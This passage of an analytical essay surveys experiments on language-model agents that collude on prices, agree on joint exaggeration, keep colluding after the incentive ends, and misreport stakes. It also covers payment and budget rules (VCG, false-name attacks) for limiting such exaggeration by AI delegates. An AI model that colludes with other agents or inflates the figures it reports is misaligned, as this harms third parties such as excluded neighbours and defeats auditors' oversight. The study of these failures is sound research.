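Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a harsher market, in which the cheapest of three sellers made the whole sale. The sellers posted prices and short messages for ten rounds, and no instruction mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed high. One of five runs was collusive with neutral instructions, none of five when the agents were advised to value long-term returns, and three of five when they were also told to have a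 patient character. Five runs each are too few to rank the instructions, but they show that sellers sometimes collude without being told to.

### From agreeing to acting

Delegates that agree to exaggerate may not go through with it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement and action separately. Its agents worked as a team on tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients, and were supposed to get the best result for everyone. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all the agents shared one channel. A judge model scored the pair's messages for collusion from 0 to 5. A separate calculation compared how close the pair and the other agents each came to the best results available to them.

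Without an instruction to collude, the pair's advantage over the others rose for 11 of 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least a point for only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models. Eleven of 19 is weak evidence by itself, since a coin flip for each model would give nine or ten on average. The private channel also let the pair exchange more messages, which could help them even without collusion.

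The pairs' writing was a poor guide to their actions. Across models, the correlation between the judge's score and the pair's advantage was slightly negative both when the researchers told the pair to collude and when they didn't, but 19 models are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. Some pairs planned together and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

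Colluding agents also failed because they lacked power or got in each other's way. In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reached their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments. In the software task, some colluders tried to sway the others by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, these tactics led the colluders to all converge on the same job, which left them more than two and a half times as far from their best result.

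Exaggerating stakes is easier than rearranging a hospital, because two delegates that have agreed on −15 and −18 only have to submit those figures and can't collide. They are therefore probably more likely to carry out what they agree on. A coalition still gains only if its members' combined reports can change the outcome. An auditor who reads the messages without checking the reports could accuse delegates that submitted honest figures and miss others that exaggerated without discussing it.

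### What keeps a coalition together

Coalitions are easier to maintain when helping an ally is free. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents each needed the same processor for ten hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. Over six trials, the agent that went first moved the third agent up four times and never chose the second, which was already next in line. In some of the logs, it wrote about creating an ally. When the favour was free, the first and third agents tended to take turns and use up the cheap hours, leaving the second unable to finish. When it cost $80, the alliance ended once the first agent had finished its job.

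Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied what happens when the original reason for colluding disappears. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on computer code. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only after seeing a complete log of the checks, but the messages were too short to hold the log, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject every time. Correct verdicts earned points, and accepting was usually correct. Once both agents had accepted each other's work twice after seeing only a summary, Cahyono saved their history and resumed from it with one thing changed, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

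| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, and an audit message names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

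Replacing one of the two agents only partly stopped the collusion. When the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 with Gemini, compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes anyway.

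This collusion was unusual because the agents could not follow the rule without rejecting good work, and ignoring it mostly led to the right verdict. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages so that the agents could send complete logs, former colluders accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that delegates would keep colluding against a third party such as Ana.

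Neighbours make many decisions together, so delegates that remember how a joint claim succeeded last month might repeat it after the decision rule has changed. Delegates with no memory of earlier decisions would have to form the coalition again each time. An organiser should probably also avoid rules nobody can follow, such as a demand for documentary proof of every claimed stake, because delegates may learn to disregard them together.

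### Exaggerating alike without messages

Suppose all three delegates in the yard run on the same model, which overstates complaints about noise by a factor of 1.5 and reports the benefits of buildings accurately. It reports Ben's stake as −15 and Caro's as −18, and leaves Ana's at +30. The total is −3, the same as if Ben and Caro had conspired to exaggerate.

Adding more delegates does not remove a shared error. If n reports each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

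σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n.

If 100 delegates make independent errors, the variance of their average error is a hundredth of σ², the variance of a single delegate's error. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.2, the variance of the average is about a fifth of σ², the same as for five independent delegates.

The closest experiments concern requests for a limited resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents each decided in every round whether to request one unit. An agent that made a request gained a point if total requests stayed within capacity and lost one otherwise. For an agent that held back, the scoring was reversed. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models. With four agents and two units, requests exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones, compared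 with an expected 31.25% if each agent had flipped a coin. The runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the researchers assigned, so model size may not explain the gap between larger and smaller models.

Delegates can overload a system without moving in step if they all lean toward making requests. In Mori and Johnson's results, three agents instructed to be optimistic exceeded a capacity of one in 89% of rounds because each requested a unit nearly every time, yet their moves were almost uncorrelated. Three agents instructed to be cautious exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds, about the same as agents that each made a request at random one time in three. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike move in step, but a shared lean is a simpler explanation that fits their own measure of diversity. A default instruction to get the best result for the user could produce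 such a lean even in delegates that run on different models.

Huang and colleagues' race for compute had a similar result, but the cause may be different. Five agents each requested between 2 and 8 units of computing power from a server that could supply 20. If the requests totaled more than 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/total)². Each agent would therefore receive 4 units if all five requested 4, but only 2 if all five requested 8. The agents exceeded the limit whether their instructions prioritized their own results, prioritized staying within the limit, or set no priority, though they did so less in the last two cases.

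Yet requesting 8 gets an agent the most computing power whatever the others do. If the other four request 4 each, an agent that requests 8 gets about 5.6. If they request 8 each, it gets 2, which is still more than it would get by requesting less. Five agents with nothing in common would also request 8 if they cared only about their own results. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a bad rule, much as simple addition leads every delegate to report the maximum, and is little evidence that similar models coordinate by accident.

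*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to isolating a shared reaction. Nine agents each had a job to place at one of two sites. Site A could complete six jobs and site B could complete two. In one version, the agents also saw a record of a recent success at A. With identical information, all nine sometimes chose A, even though each was acting on correct evidence. A then completed six jobs and B none, whereas sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. An organiser who publishes a straw poll similarly gives every delegate the same evidence, and delegates on the losing side may all raise their claims at once.

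Small trials may not show how a large group will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations in which random pairs of agents each chose one of two words. Agents scored points for choosing the same word and remembered their last five encounters. The populations usually settled on one word. Sometimes individual agents already preferred that word, sometimes they had no initial preference, and sometimes they had initially preferred the other word. For one pair of words, agents running on Llama 3.1 reversed their individual preference only in groups of six or more.

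Larger populations were more predictable. For a given model and set of words, every population above a certain size that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. To study large groups, the researchers measured how a model responds to each possible memory and used those measurements to simulate the agents.

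These agents earned points for agreeing, and delegates reporting stakes normally don't. But an aggregator that discounts figures far from the average would reward agreement, and delegates that exchange information over several decisions might then settle on a common level of exaggeration. Flint and colleagues' results suggest that a designer couldn't predict that level by testing one delegate, or even a small group.

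### One person as several participants

A person who controls several participants avoids the usual difficulties of a coalition, because its members all want the same thing, keep the secret and need no share of the gain. When the aggregator limits reports to between -100 and +100 and every delegate in the yard reports at the limit, Ana loses by 100. If she invents two tenants who also report +100, the total becomes +100 and the workshop goes ahead. She would also win a head count, by three votes to two. Her stake is 30, so inventing the two tenants is worthwhile if each false identity costs her less than 15.

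The invented tenants can also make modest claims. Ten reporting +5 each add as much as one reporting +50, and none looks suspicious alone. A guarantee against coalitions of up to five participants does not cover one person with six accounts, so its protection depends on how well the organiser checks identities.

People did this on a large scale before modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, mostly in the names of people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used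 software to submit over 7.7 million comments under invented names.

The broadband campaign paid about 50 cents per comment, so false identities were already cheap where nobody checked them. Investigators can often spot copied text, but a language model can write a different comment for every false name. It can also answer follow-up questions, which matters more when an aggregator interviews participants about their stakes than when it counts letters.

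### What carries over to reported stakes

None of the experiments above had delegates report how much their principals stood to gain or lose from a shared decision, and there seems to be no direct test yet of delegates exaggerating those stakes together. The closest studies involve delegates that misreport individually. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* treats strategic voting as a problem for a single voter. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, the agents that benefited from misreporting did so at others' expense, but they did not plan it together.

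Some of the evidence on prices probably understates the problem. A price cartel is fragile because each member gains by cheating on the others. In Huang and colleagues' market, three sellers that charge 15 for something that costs them 10 make about 1.67 each, while one that slightly undercuts the others makes almost 5. When reports are simply added together, Ben has no such reason to cheat. If he has promised Caro to report −15, going back to −10 can only make the workshop more likely to go ahead. The coalition needs no trust or punishment as long as its members want the same outcome and exaggerating has no downside for them.

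Joint exaggeration becomes somewhat fragile again when exaggerating can hurt the person who does it. If it risks embarrassment, Ben and Caro would each rather leave it to the other. Payments can discourage exaggeration in a similar way, but a payment rule that makes honesty best for each person alone can still fail when people act as a group. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) tries to fix this weakness.

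Honesty could also make delegates less willing to collude over stakes than over prices. A delegate that reports −15 for a stake of −10 has said something false, while a seller that asks $96 for a lot that cost $80 has not. The false limit prices and invented facts in the negotiation studies suggest that many models wouldn't refuse to misreport stakes, but nobody has compared the two kinds of collusion directly.

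### When coordination does less harm

Opposing coalitions can offset each other when they exaggerate equally, and the two largest groups of fake comments in 2017 were close in size. But this requires both sides to be equally well organised. Even if the fake comments balance, an official who has to read 18 million of them learns little from the real ones.

Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. When Agrawal and colleagues combined three GPT-4.1 sellers with two running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average price was $89.37, between the $91.44 of an all-GPT group and the $88.63 of an all-Claude group. The lower price than in the all-GPT group could simply mean that Claude was more willing to compromise. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where a different model replaced one of the colluders. Mixing models may do more to prevent shared errors,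 since Cahyono cites earlier work in which models from the same family converged on the same choice more often when they couldn't communicate.

Delegates can also coordinate honestly. Suppose a development would benefit its owner by 30 and harm each of 200 residents by 0.2, or 40 in total. Few residents would spend an evening at a meeting over 0.2, so the owner may be the only person who reports a stake. Delegates that tell each other about the decision and submit every resident's true figure would correct the result.

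A deal that involves false reports can still leave people better off in total. Suppose the three households decide by majority vote on a shed for Ben and a pond for Caro. Each project is worth 8 to the household that wants it and −3 to each of the others. If the delegates vote honestly, both projects lose two to one. If Ben's and Caro's delegates agree to vote for each other's project, each claims to want something its principal dislikes, and both projects pass. Ben and Caro each gain 5 and Ana loses 6, a total gain of 4.

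If each project were worth only 4 to the household that wants it, Ben and Caro would still gain 1 each from the same deal, but the total would be −4. Their delegates could exchange identical messages in both cases, so an organiser can tell the harmful deal from the useful one only by knowing the true stakes. Banning such deals would prevent both.

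## Making exaggeration costly with payments

Under simple addition, Ben can stop the workshop by reporting −20 or any larger objection, and he pays nothing for the false report. An organiser can remove the gain from exaggerating, without learning Ben's true stake, by charging people for the effect their reports have on the outcome.

### The pivot payment

As before, the organiser adds up the reports, and the workshop goes ahead if the sum is positive. The organiser then repeats the sum, leaving out one household at a time. If leaving out a household would change the decision, that household is pivotal, and it pays an amount equal to the net loss its report causes the others, according to their own reports.

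With honest reports, the sum is 30 − 10 − 12 = +8. Without Ana it would be −22 and the workshop would not go ahead. Her report makes Ben and Caro worse off by 22 in total, so she pays 22. The workshop is worth 30 to her, so she still gains 8. Without Ben the sum would be +18, and without Caro +20, so the workshop would go ahead in either case and neither of them pays.

Suppose Ben's delegate reports −40 instead. The sum is −22, so the workshop does not go ahead. The other two reports add up to +18, so Ben is now pivotal and pays 18 to avoid a loss of 10. This leaves him 8 worse off than an honest report would have. A report of −20 or −4,000 would also have cost him 18, since the payment depends on the others' reports, not the size of his own.

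The same reasoning works for any participant. Let v be their true stake and S the sum of the others' reports. They end up with v + S if the project goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, minus the same amount in either case, which their own report cannot affect. So they want the project to go ahead exactly when v + S is positive, and an honest report makes it go ahead in exactly those cases.

Economists call this family of rules VCG, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates their results to between 1961 and 1973. One example is the second-price auction, in which the winner pays what the item was worth to the second-highest bidder, who would otherwise have won it.

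A user who tells a delegate to avoid charges may regret it. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that anyone can avoid being pivotal by reporting that the project is worth exactly their share of its cost. In the yard, that means reporting 0. Ana would pay nothing, but she would lose the workshop and the 8 she would have kept.

Under this rule, nobody pays for a false claim that doesn't change the outcome. If Ben reports −17, the sum is +1, so the workshop goes ahead and he pays nothing, but Ana pays 29 instead of 22. Ben would gain from this only if he received some of her money, so the organiser can't simply pass her payment on to the neighbours who claim to be suffering. They therefore go uncompensated, even though Ana pays for their losses.

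### When two false claims are both free

Now suppose Ben and Caro both report −40. The sum is −50, so the workshop does not go ahead. Without Ben, the sum would be 30 − 40 = −10 and the workshop still would not go ahead, so he isn't pivotal. The same is true of Caro. Neither pays anything, and Ben avoids a loss of 10 while Caro avoids a loss of 12.

Neither of them gains by going back to the truth, as Ben's results show:

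| | Caro reports −12 | Caro reports −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben reports −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ben reports −40 | −18 | 0 |

When Caro reports −40, Ben gets 0 whatever he reports. Ben and Caro therefore don't need a contract or a punishment for cheating, only a shared expectation that both will make the false claim. Each person's false claim spares the other a payment. If Ben went back to −10, the workshop would still be off, but Caro would be pivotal and would pay 20 to avoid a loss of 12.

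Exaggerating makes sense only if Ben's expectation about Caro is firm, though. If he is wrong and she reports −12, his false report leaves him 18 worse off, while an honest one would have left him 10 worse off. An honest report never leaves him worse off than a false one, so a delegate that cares only about Ben and has any doubt about Caro should report −10. If the reports were simply added up, the delegate could exaggerate without that risk.

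Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that coalitions can manipulate rules of this kind, even though honesty is best for each person acting alone.

Limits on claims can help a small group. Ben and Caro both avoid paying for their false claims only if each claim is large enough to stop the workshop without the other. Each household would have to report −30, three times Ben's true stake. If the neighbours reject any claim of more than 1.5 times the truth, Ben can report −15 and Caro −18. The workshop still stops, but both are now pivotal, so Ben pays 12 and Caro pays 15, more than the losses they avoid. The same two reports succeeded under simple addition.

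In a large group, the payments add very little protection. Take k opponents with a true stake of −s each and an honest total of M in favour. To stop the project without anyone paying, k − 1 of them must be enough, so each must inflate by a factor of

(M + k·s) / ((k − 1)·s).

With M = 80 and s = 2, this is about 3.2 for twenty opponents and 1.52 for eighty, slightly more than the 3 and 1.5 that were enough under simple addition. If the delegates of all eighty opponents ran on a model that habitually overstates complaints by a little more than half, they would reach 1.52 without any plan to do so.

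### One person under two names

Ben doesn't need Caro's help if he can register a lodger who doesn't exist. He reports −40 for himself and −40 for the lodger, and Caro honestly reports −12. The sum is −62. Removing either Ben's report or the lodger's would leave it at −22, which is still negative, so neither is pivotal and Ben pays nothing.

Ben could still choose the reports badly. Two reports of −10 would stop the workshop, but each would be pivotal and cost him 8, so he would pay 16 to avoid a loss of 10. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives an auction example in which the attack also hurts the attacker.

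False names can also remove a payment without any exaggeration. Suppose Ana splits her true 30 among four invented tenants who report +7.5 each. The total is still +8, so the workshop correctly goes ahead. Removing any one of these tenants would still leave +0.5, so none is pivotal, and Ana avoids the 22 she should have paid. Her claims add up to her true stake, so an auditor who compared the two would find an inflation ratio of 1.

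Honest people could get the same discount. Four real adults who share a flat and each value the workshop at 7.5 would pay nothing, while a single owner with a stake of 30 would pay 22. An organiser therefore has to decide what counts as one participant before collecting reports.

Auction theorists found this problem when bidding moved online. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* repeats an example from a 1999 paper by Sakurai and colleagues, in which a bidder wants two items and a rival bids 5 for the pair. If the bidder wins both items under one name, they pay 5. If they use two names and bid 4 on a different item under each, they pay 5 − 4 = 1 per name, for a total of 2.

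Makoto Yokoo and co-authors developed the theory of these false-name bids in the following years and designed auctions in which bidders never gain by using false names. Later work, such as *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011), builds on the theory. According to *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, the main drawback of these auctions is that the items often don't go to the bidders who value them most, because the rules have to guard against attacks that may never happen.

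*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder in an ordinary VCG auction gains nothing by using false names if each additional item adds less to the other bidders' combined value than the one before. This result covers bids for separate items, so it offers no protection in a yes-or-no decision about a shared project, where Ana's four tenants succeed against two honest neighbours.

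### Whether delegates are honest when honesty is best

Even without coalitions or false names, a payment rule helps only if delegates respond to it as the theory predicts, and people often don't. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares models with published experiments on people. In one of those experiments, only about half of participants in a second-price auction bid their true value, and about 40% bid more.

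GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little, while GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its value. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid, as people do. Bidding too little also does harm. If Ana's delegate reported 20 instead of 30, the sum would be −2 and she would lose a workshop that should have gone ahead.

Changing how an auction collects bids reduces the errors. *Engineering Simplicity* tests a second-price auction in two formats, one with sealed bids and one with an ascending clock, where the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The outcome should be the same in both. Values ranged from $0 to $49, and the table shows the average difference between bid and value.

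| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Better explanations also reduced errors. Describing what would happen in each case roughly halved them. In a task where agents ranked schools, briefly explaining why honesty was safe cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that asked agents to plan ahead or to think about their opponents' beliefs made the results worse overall. An organiser who uses pivot payments should therefore tell delegates plainly that an honest report can't hurt their users, and should not ask them to think strategically.

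When the agents' bids improved, their written plans showed no matching improvement in understanding, so an organiser should test what delegates report rather than how well they explain it. The researchers deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones left little room for improvement. The two auction studies share three authors and three models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

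*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested agents running on more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents, acting for example as job seekers, ranked five places under rules that involve no payments. Under deferred acceptance, a rule that makes honest ranking the best strategy, they ranked honestly much more often than people, who had done so 45% to 55% of the time in a comparable experiment. In every setting, at least 86% of outcomes were stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both have preferred each other to the match they got. When the agents were instead paired at random and negotiated freely, 60% of outcomes were stable in the best setting.

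However, top trading cycles, another rule under which honesty is the best strategy, did not always produce more honest reports than a rule under which lying can be advantageous. In some settings, fewer than half of its outcomes were efficient, although honest reports would have made all of them efficient. This may be partly because the prompts explained the procedures but did not say whether honesty was the best strategy.

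Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a VCG-style auction with two Llama models. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 90 in only one. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule that guarantees honesty with one model may not do so with another. But Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. Because its errors changed neither the winner nor the price, they are weak evidence that the model would give up a real gain or pursue a false one.

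None of these auctions gave agents a strong reason to exaggerate, but *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did. Six agents competed for two places by stating how confident they were, from 0 to 1, that their contribution was relevant. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff.

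The researchers then gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report. When the rule added a reward for accuracy to the benefit of being selected, 75.3% still crossed the cutoff. When it also cancelled that benefit, only 2.1% did. Adding a pivot charge and a credit for verified results brought the figure to 0.8%.

Most of that improvement came before the pivot charge, and it relied on Zhou and colleagues being able to check whether a contribution was relevant and reward accuracy accordingly. A stakes auditor can't do this, because nobody can check afterwards whether the noise was worth −10 to Ben. The pivot charge and credit helped more when payoff calculations were imprecise. In simulations with small errors in those calculations, they cut the share of reports that wrongly changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%.

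Zhou and colleagues also simulated a version with the pivot charge but no reward for accuracy. In a task on diagnosing database faults, the reports were off by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many different reports led to the same selection, so the simulated agents had no reason to choose the honest one. Ben's claim of −17 was free for the same reason. An organiser who collects reports under a pivot rule shouldn't reuse them as a measure of harm, for instance to set compensation.

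*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a broader objection. It claims to prove that no VCG payments can guarantee honesty from language-model agents, because the guarantee needs a fixed valuation and the agents' preferences change with the prompt. But a delegate acts for a principal, and the principal's preferences are the ones that count. Ben's dislike of noise doesn't change with his delegate's prompt, so an accurate report of it is still best for him.

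A prompt can still distort a delegate's estimate of what is at stake for the person it represents. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) offers some reassurance about such errors. It shows that when VCG payments are based on costs learned from participants' feedback, the gain from false feedback is, with high probability, limited by the error in what the system has learned.

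### Who can pay, and where the money goes

The proof that honesty is best assumes that everyone can pay and that a unit of money matters equally to them however much they have already spent. Suppose the workshop would harm Caro by 25 instead of 12. The true total is then −5, so her honest report stops the workshop, but she has to pay 20. If she has only 15 to spend, she can't afford to report honestly, and the workshop goes ahead and harms her by 25.

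Even when everyone can pay, adding up money values favours whoever has more money. The pivot payment makes people report those values accurately but does not correct for differences in wealth. One response is to give everyone an equal budget of something other than money, but this has its own problems.

The payments also have to leave the group, or at least go somewhere that doesn't reward anyone for a false report. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives an example in which three people would share a cost of 30 equally. The project is worth 4, 3 and 22 to them, so their net gains after paying 10 each would be −6, −7 and +12. The total is −1, so the project does not go ahead. The first and second people are both pivotal and pay 5 and 6 respectively, so the group loses 11 to avoid a project that would have cost it 1 overall.

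The *Primer* notes that every feasible truthful rule for this kind of decision has the same defect. The payment rule also gives people a motive to collude even when they agree with the decision. If the first two each reported −13, the project would still fail and neither would pay. If the money goes to the organiser, the organiser profits from close decisions and may not be eager to look for false identities that raise someone else's bill.

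Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed a way to keep the money in the group. Each person pays for the expected effect of their report on the others, given what everyone believes about the others' stakes, rather than its actual effect.

A version with only Ana and Ben shows how this works. Ana's stake is either +15 or +30, and Ben's is either −10 or −20. Both households know that all four combinations are equally likely. If Ben claims −20 instead of −10, the workshop fails when Ana's stake is 15, which is half the time. She loses 7.5 on average, so Ben pays her 7.5 for claiming −20. If Ana claims +30 instead of +15, the workshop goes ahead when Ben's stake is −20, also half the time. He loses 10 on average, so Ana pays him 10 for claiming +30.

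If Ben's true stake is −10, exaggerating saves him 5 on average but costs him 7.5, so he does better to be honest. The neighbours keep all the money among themselves. Ben also pays for a high claim whether or not it is pivotal, so two neighbours couldn't make each other's exaggeration free. But in a larger group, each of them would receive part of what the other paid.

Balancing the budget weakens the guarantee. Honesty is best only on average, and only if the others are honest and everyone shares the right beliefs about the possible stakes. A well-informed delegate can gain by exaggerating. For example, if Ben's delegate finds out that Ana's stake is 15, it can claim −20, pay 7.5 and save him 10. Delegates that are good at inferring other people's values would therefore make this rule less reliable, whereas under the pivot payment that knowledge doesn't help a delegate acting alone.

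### Bargaining between personal agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes letting people's agents negotiate prices directly. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little money or effort. Bargaining with thousands of neighbours has always taken a lot of both, but Krier expects personal agents to change that. The agent of someone whose child has asthma might set a high price for diesel lorries entering the street, and a delivery company's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route.

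Krier recognises that people might demand absurd prices, for example when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. He suggests that the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. In his view, honesty is then the smartest move, because overstating that minimum "just risks killing the deal" and doesn't raise the owner's own payment.

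That is right for most of the owners, but not all. If everyone has to agree, the common price can't be lower than the highest minimum, so the owner with that minimum sets it. Say three owners would accept 10, 12 and 15, and the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90. With honest entries, the price is 15 each, or 45 in total, and the deal has a 75% chance. But the third owner gains nothing from a price of 15. That owner's expected gain is highest with an entry of 22.5, an inflation ratio of 1.5. This would bring a gain of 7.5 if the deal went through, but it halves the chance of a deal to 37.5%.

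The club would come closer to the honesty Krier wants if the developer named the price and each owner's agent could only accept or refuse. No owner could then raise the price by exaggerating, as long as the developer never made a second offer.

Krier adds two further safeguards. The first is a fee for people who habitually name very high prices. It could be a percentage of the price they claim, charged at regular intervals. Someone who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would have to pay tax on $10 million. Unlike a pivot payment, this fee doesn't disappear when two neighbours exaggerate together. But people whose high claims are true also have to pay it, which gives them a reason to understate when they don't expect anyone to test the claim.

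His other safeguard requires a coalition that blocks a project to reimburse the people who lose from the block. In the yard, this would solve the problem of the two free claims, because Ben and Caro would owe Ana 30 between them for stopping the workshop, more than the 22 they save. But the organiser has to know who belongs to the coalition, and Ana's delegate now has a reason to claim that she lost 60.

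Krier's scheme keeps some matters outside the market. The state would enforce the law and forbid catastrophic risks, which he says no one should bargain over, and people would have equal votes on community values. But he gives neighbourhood character as an example of such a value, and later lets the developer buy the residents' consent to an ugly building. If the workshop's fumes would make Caro's child ill, her neighbours could likewise disagree about whether that is a harm with a price or a reason to refuse. They would have to settle this before any delegate names a figure.

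Krier also concedes that the outcome of bargaining depends on who holds the rights at the start and how much money people have. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. Krier would leave the starting rights to the law and democratic politics, and have governments or charities pay for basic agents for people who can't afford one, as they do for public defenders. He expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, and compares them to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

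Readers raised two objections on the Cosmos Institute page that carries the essay. One was that some of the effort Krier wants to eliminate is useful because it shows that people care. A resident who gives up an evening to oppose the workshop provides some evidence of a real stake, whereas a delegate can object to every project in the city with almost no effort. This objection supports charging for claims in some form once delegates make them effortless.

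The other objection was that if contracts governed everything, the gains could go to "those with better agents (i.e. the rich)", since agents could differ in intelligence more than people do. The pivot payment reduces one part of that advantage, because a clever delegate acting alone can't do better than report honestly. The advantage remains in open bargaining. Sellers in Project Deal got higher prices with the stronger model, so someone with a voucher for a basic agent would probably still lose out.

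## Limiting exaggeration without money

Many groups can't or won't charge their members for influence. An organiser can instead give everyone the same limited amount of influence to spread over several decisions. A strong claim on one decision then leaves less influence for the others.

### A hundred points for two decisions

Suppose the three households also have to decide on a greenhouse that Ben wants. Each household gets 100 points to spread over the two projects, for or against, and a project goes ahead if its points add up to more than zero. Honest delegates spend the points in proportion to their principals' true stakes:

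| | True stake in workshop | True stake in greenhouse | Points on workshop | Points on greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +30 | −6 | +83.3 | −16.7 |
| Ben | −10 | +25 | −28.6 | +71.4 |
| Caro | −12 | −8 | −60.0 | −40.0 |
| Total | +8 | +11 | −5.3 | +14.7 |

A head count would reject both projects by two to one, although both have positive true totals. The points rule rightly approves the greenhouse, because Ben wants it much more than Ana and Caro mind it, but it wrongly rejects the workshop. Caro has 20 at stake over the two projects and Ana has 36, yet both have 100 points, so each unit of Caro's stakes counts 1.8 times as much as each unit of Ana's. The organiser could give Ana more points, but would have to take her word that she has more at stake.

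Like rescaling, a budget makes it useless to multiply all of a principal's figures by the same number. But a delegate can still move points to where they have more effect. If Ana's delegate puts all 100 points on the workshop, it passes by 11.4. The greenhouse was going ahead anyway, so Ana loses nothing by dropping her opposition to it, and she gains 30. The false report even helps the group, because both projects should go ahead and now do.

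Caro's delegate can respond, though, and then Ana's can respond again:

| Change | Workshop total | Greenhouse total | What goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three delegates are honest | −5.3 | +14.7 | Greenhouse |
| Ana's delegate puts all its points on the workshop | +11.4 | +31.4 | Both |
| Caro's delegate moves 12 points from the greenhouse to the workshop | −0.6 | +43.4 | Greenhouse |
| Ana's delegate puts all its points against the greenhouse | −100.6 | −56.6 | Neither |

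Then no household can do better by changing only its own points. The group ends up with nothing, even though honest reports would have gotten it the greenhouse.

If the delegates submit their points at the same time, each has to predict what the others will do. Ana does best to put all her points on the workshop if Caro's delegate is honest, and all of them against the greenhouse if Caro's delegate has moved those 12 points. If a delegate can't predict what the others will do, and both decisions seem equally likely to be close, it does best to put all its points on the decision where its household has more at stake. If every delegate does that, each household in effect has one vote, cast on the decision it cares about most.

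### Rationing strong claims over many decisions

An organiser can prevent exaggeration from piling up by limiting how often each household may make a strong claim. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) analyses how well this can work. In its simplest example, two people face a yes-or-no decision, and each person's stake is equally likely to be −2, −1, +1 or +2. If the rule adds up the claims, anyone with a stake of +1 does better to claim +2, and anyone with a stake of −1 does better to claim −2. With 100 such decisions, the rule can instead require each person to claim each of the four values exactly 25 times, then add up the claims on each decision as if they were true.

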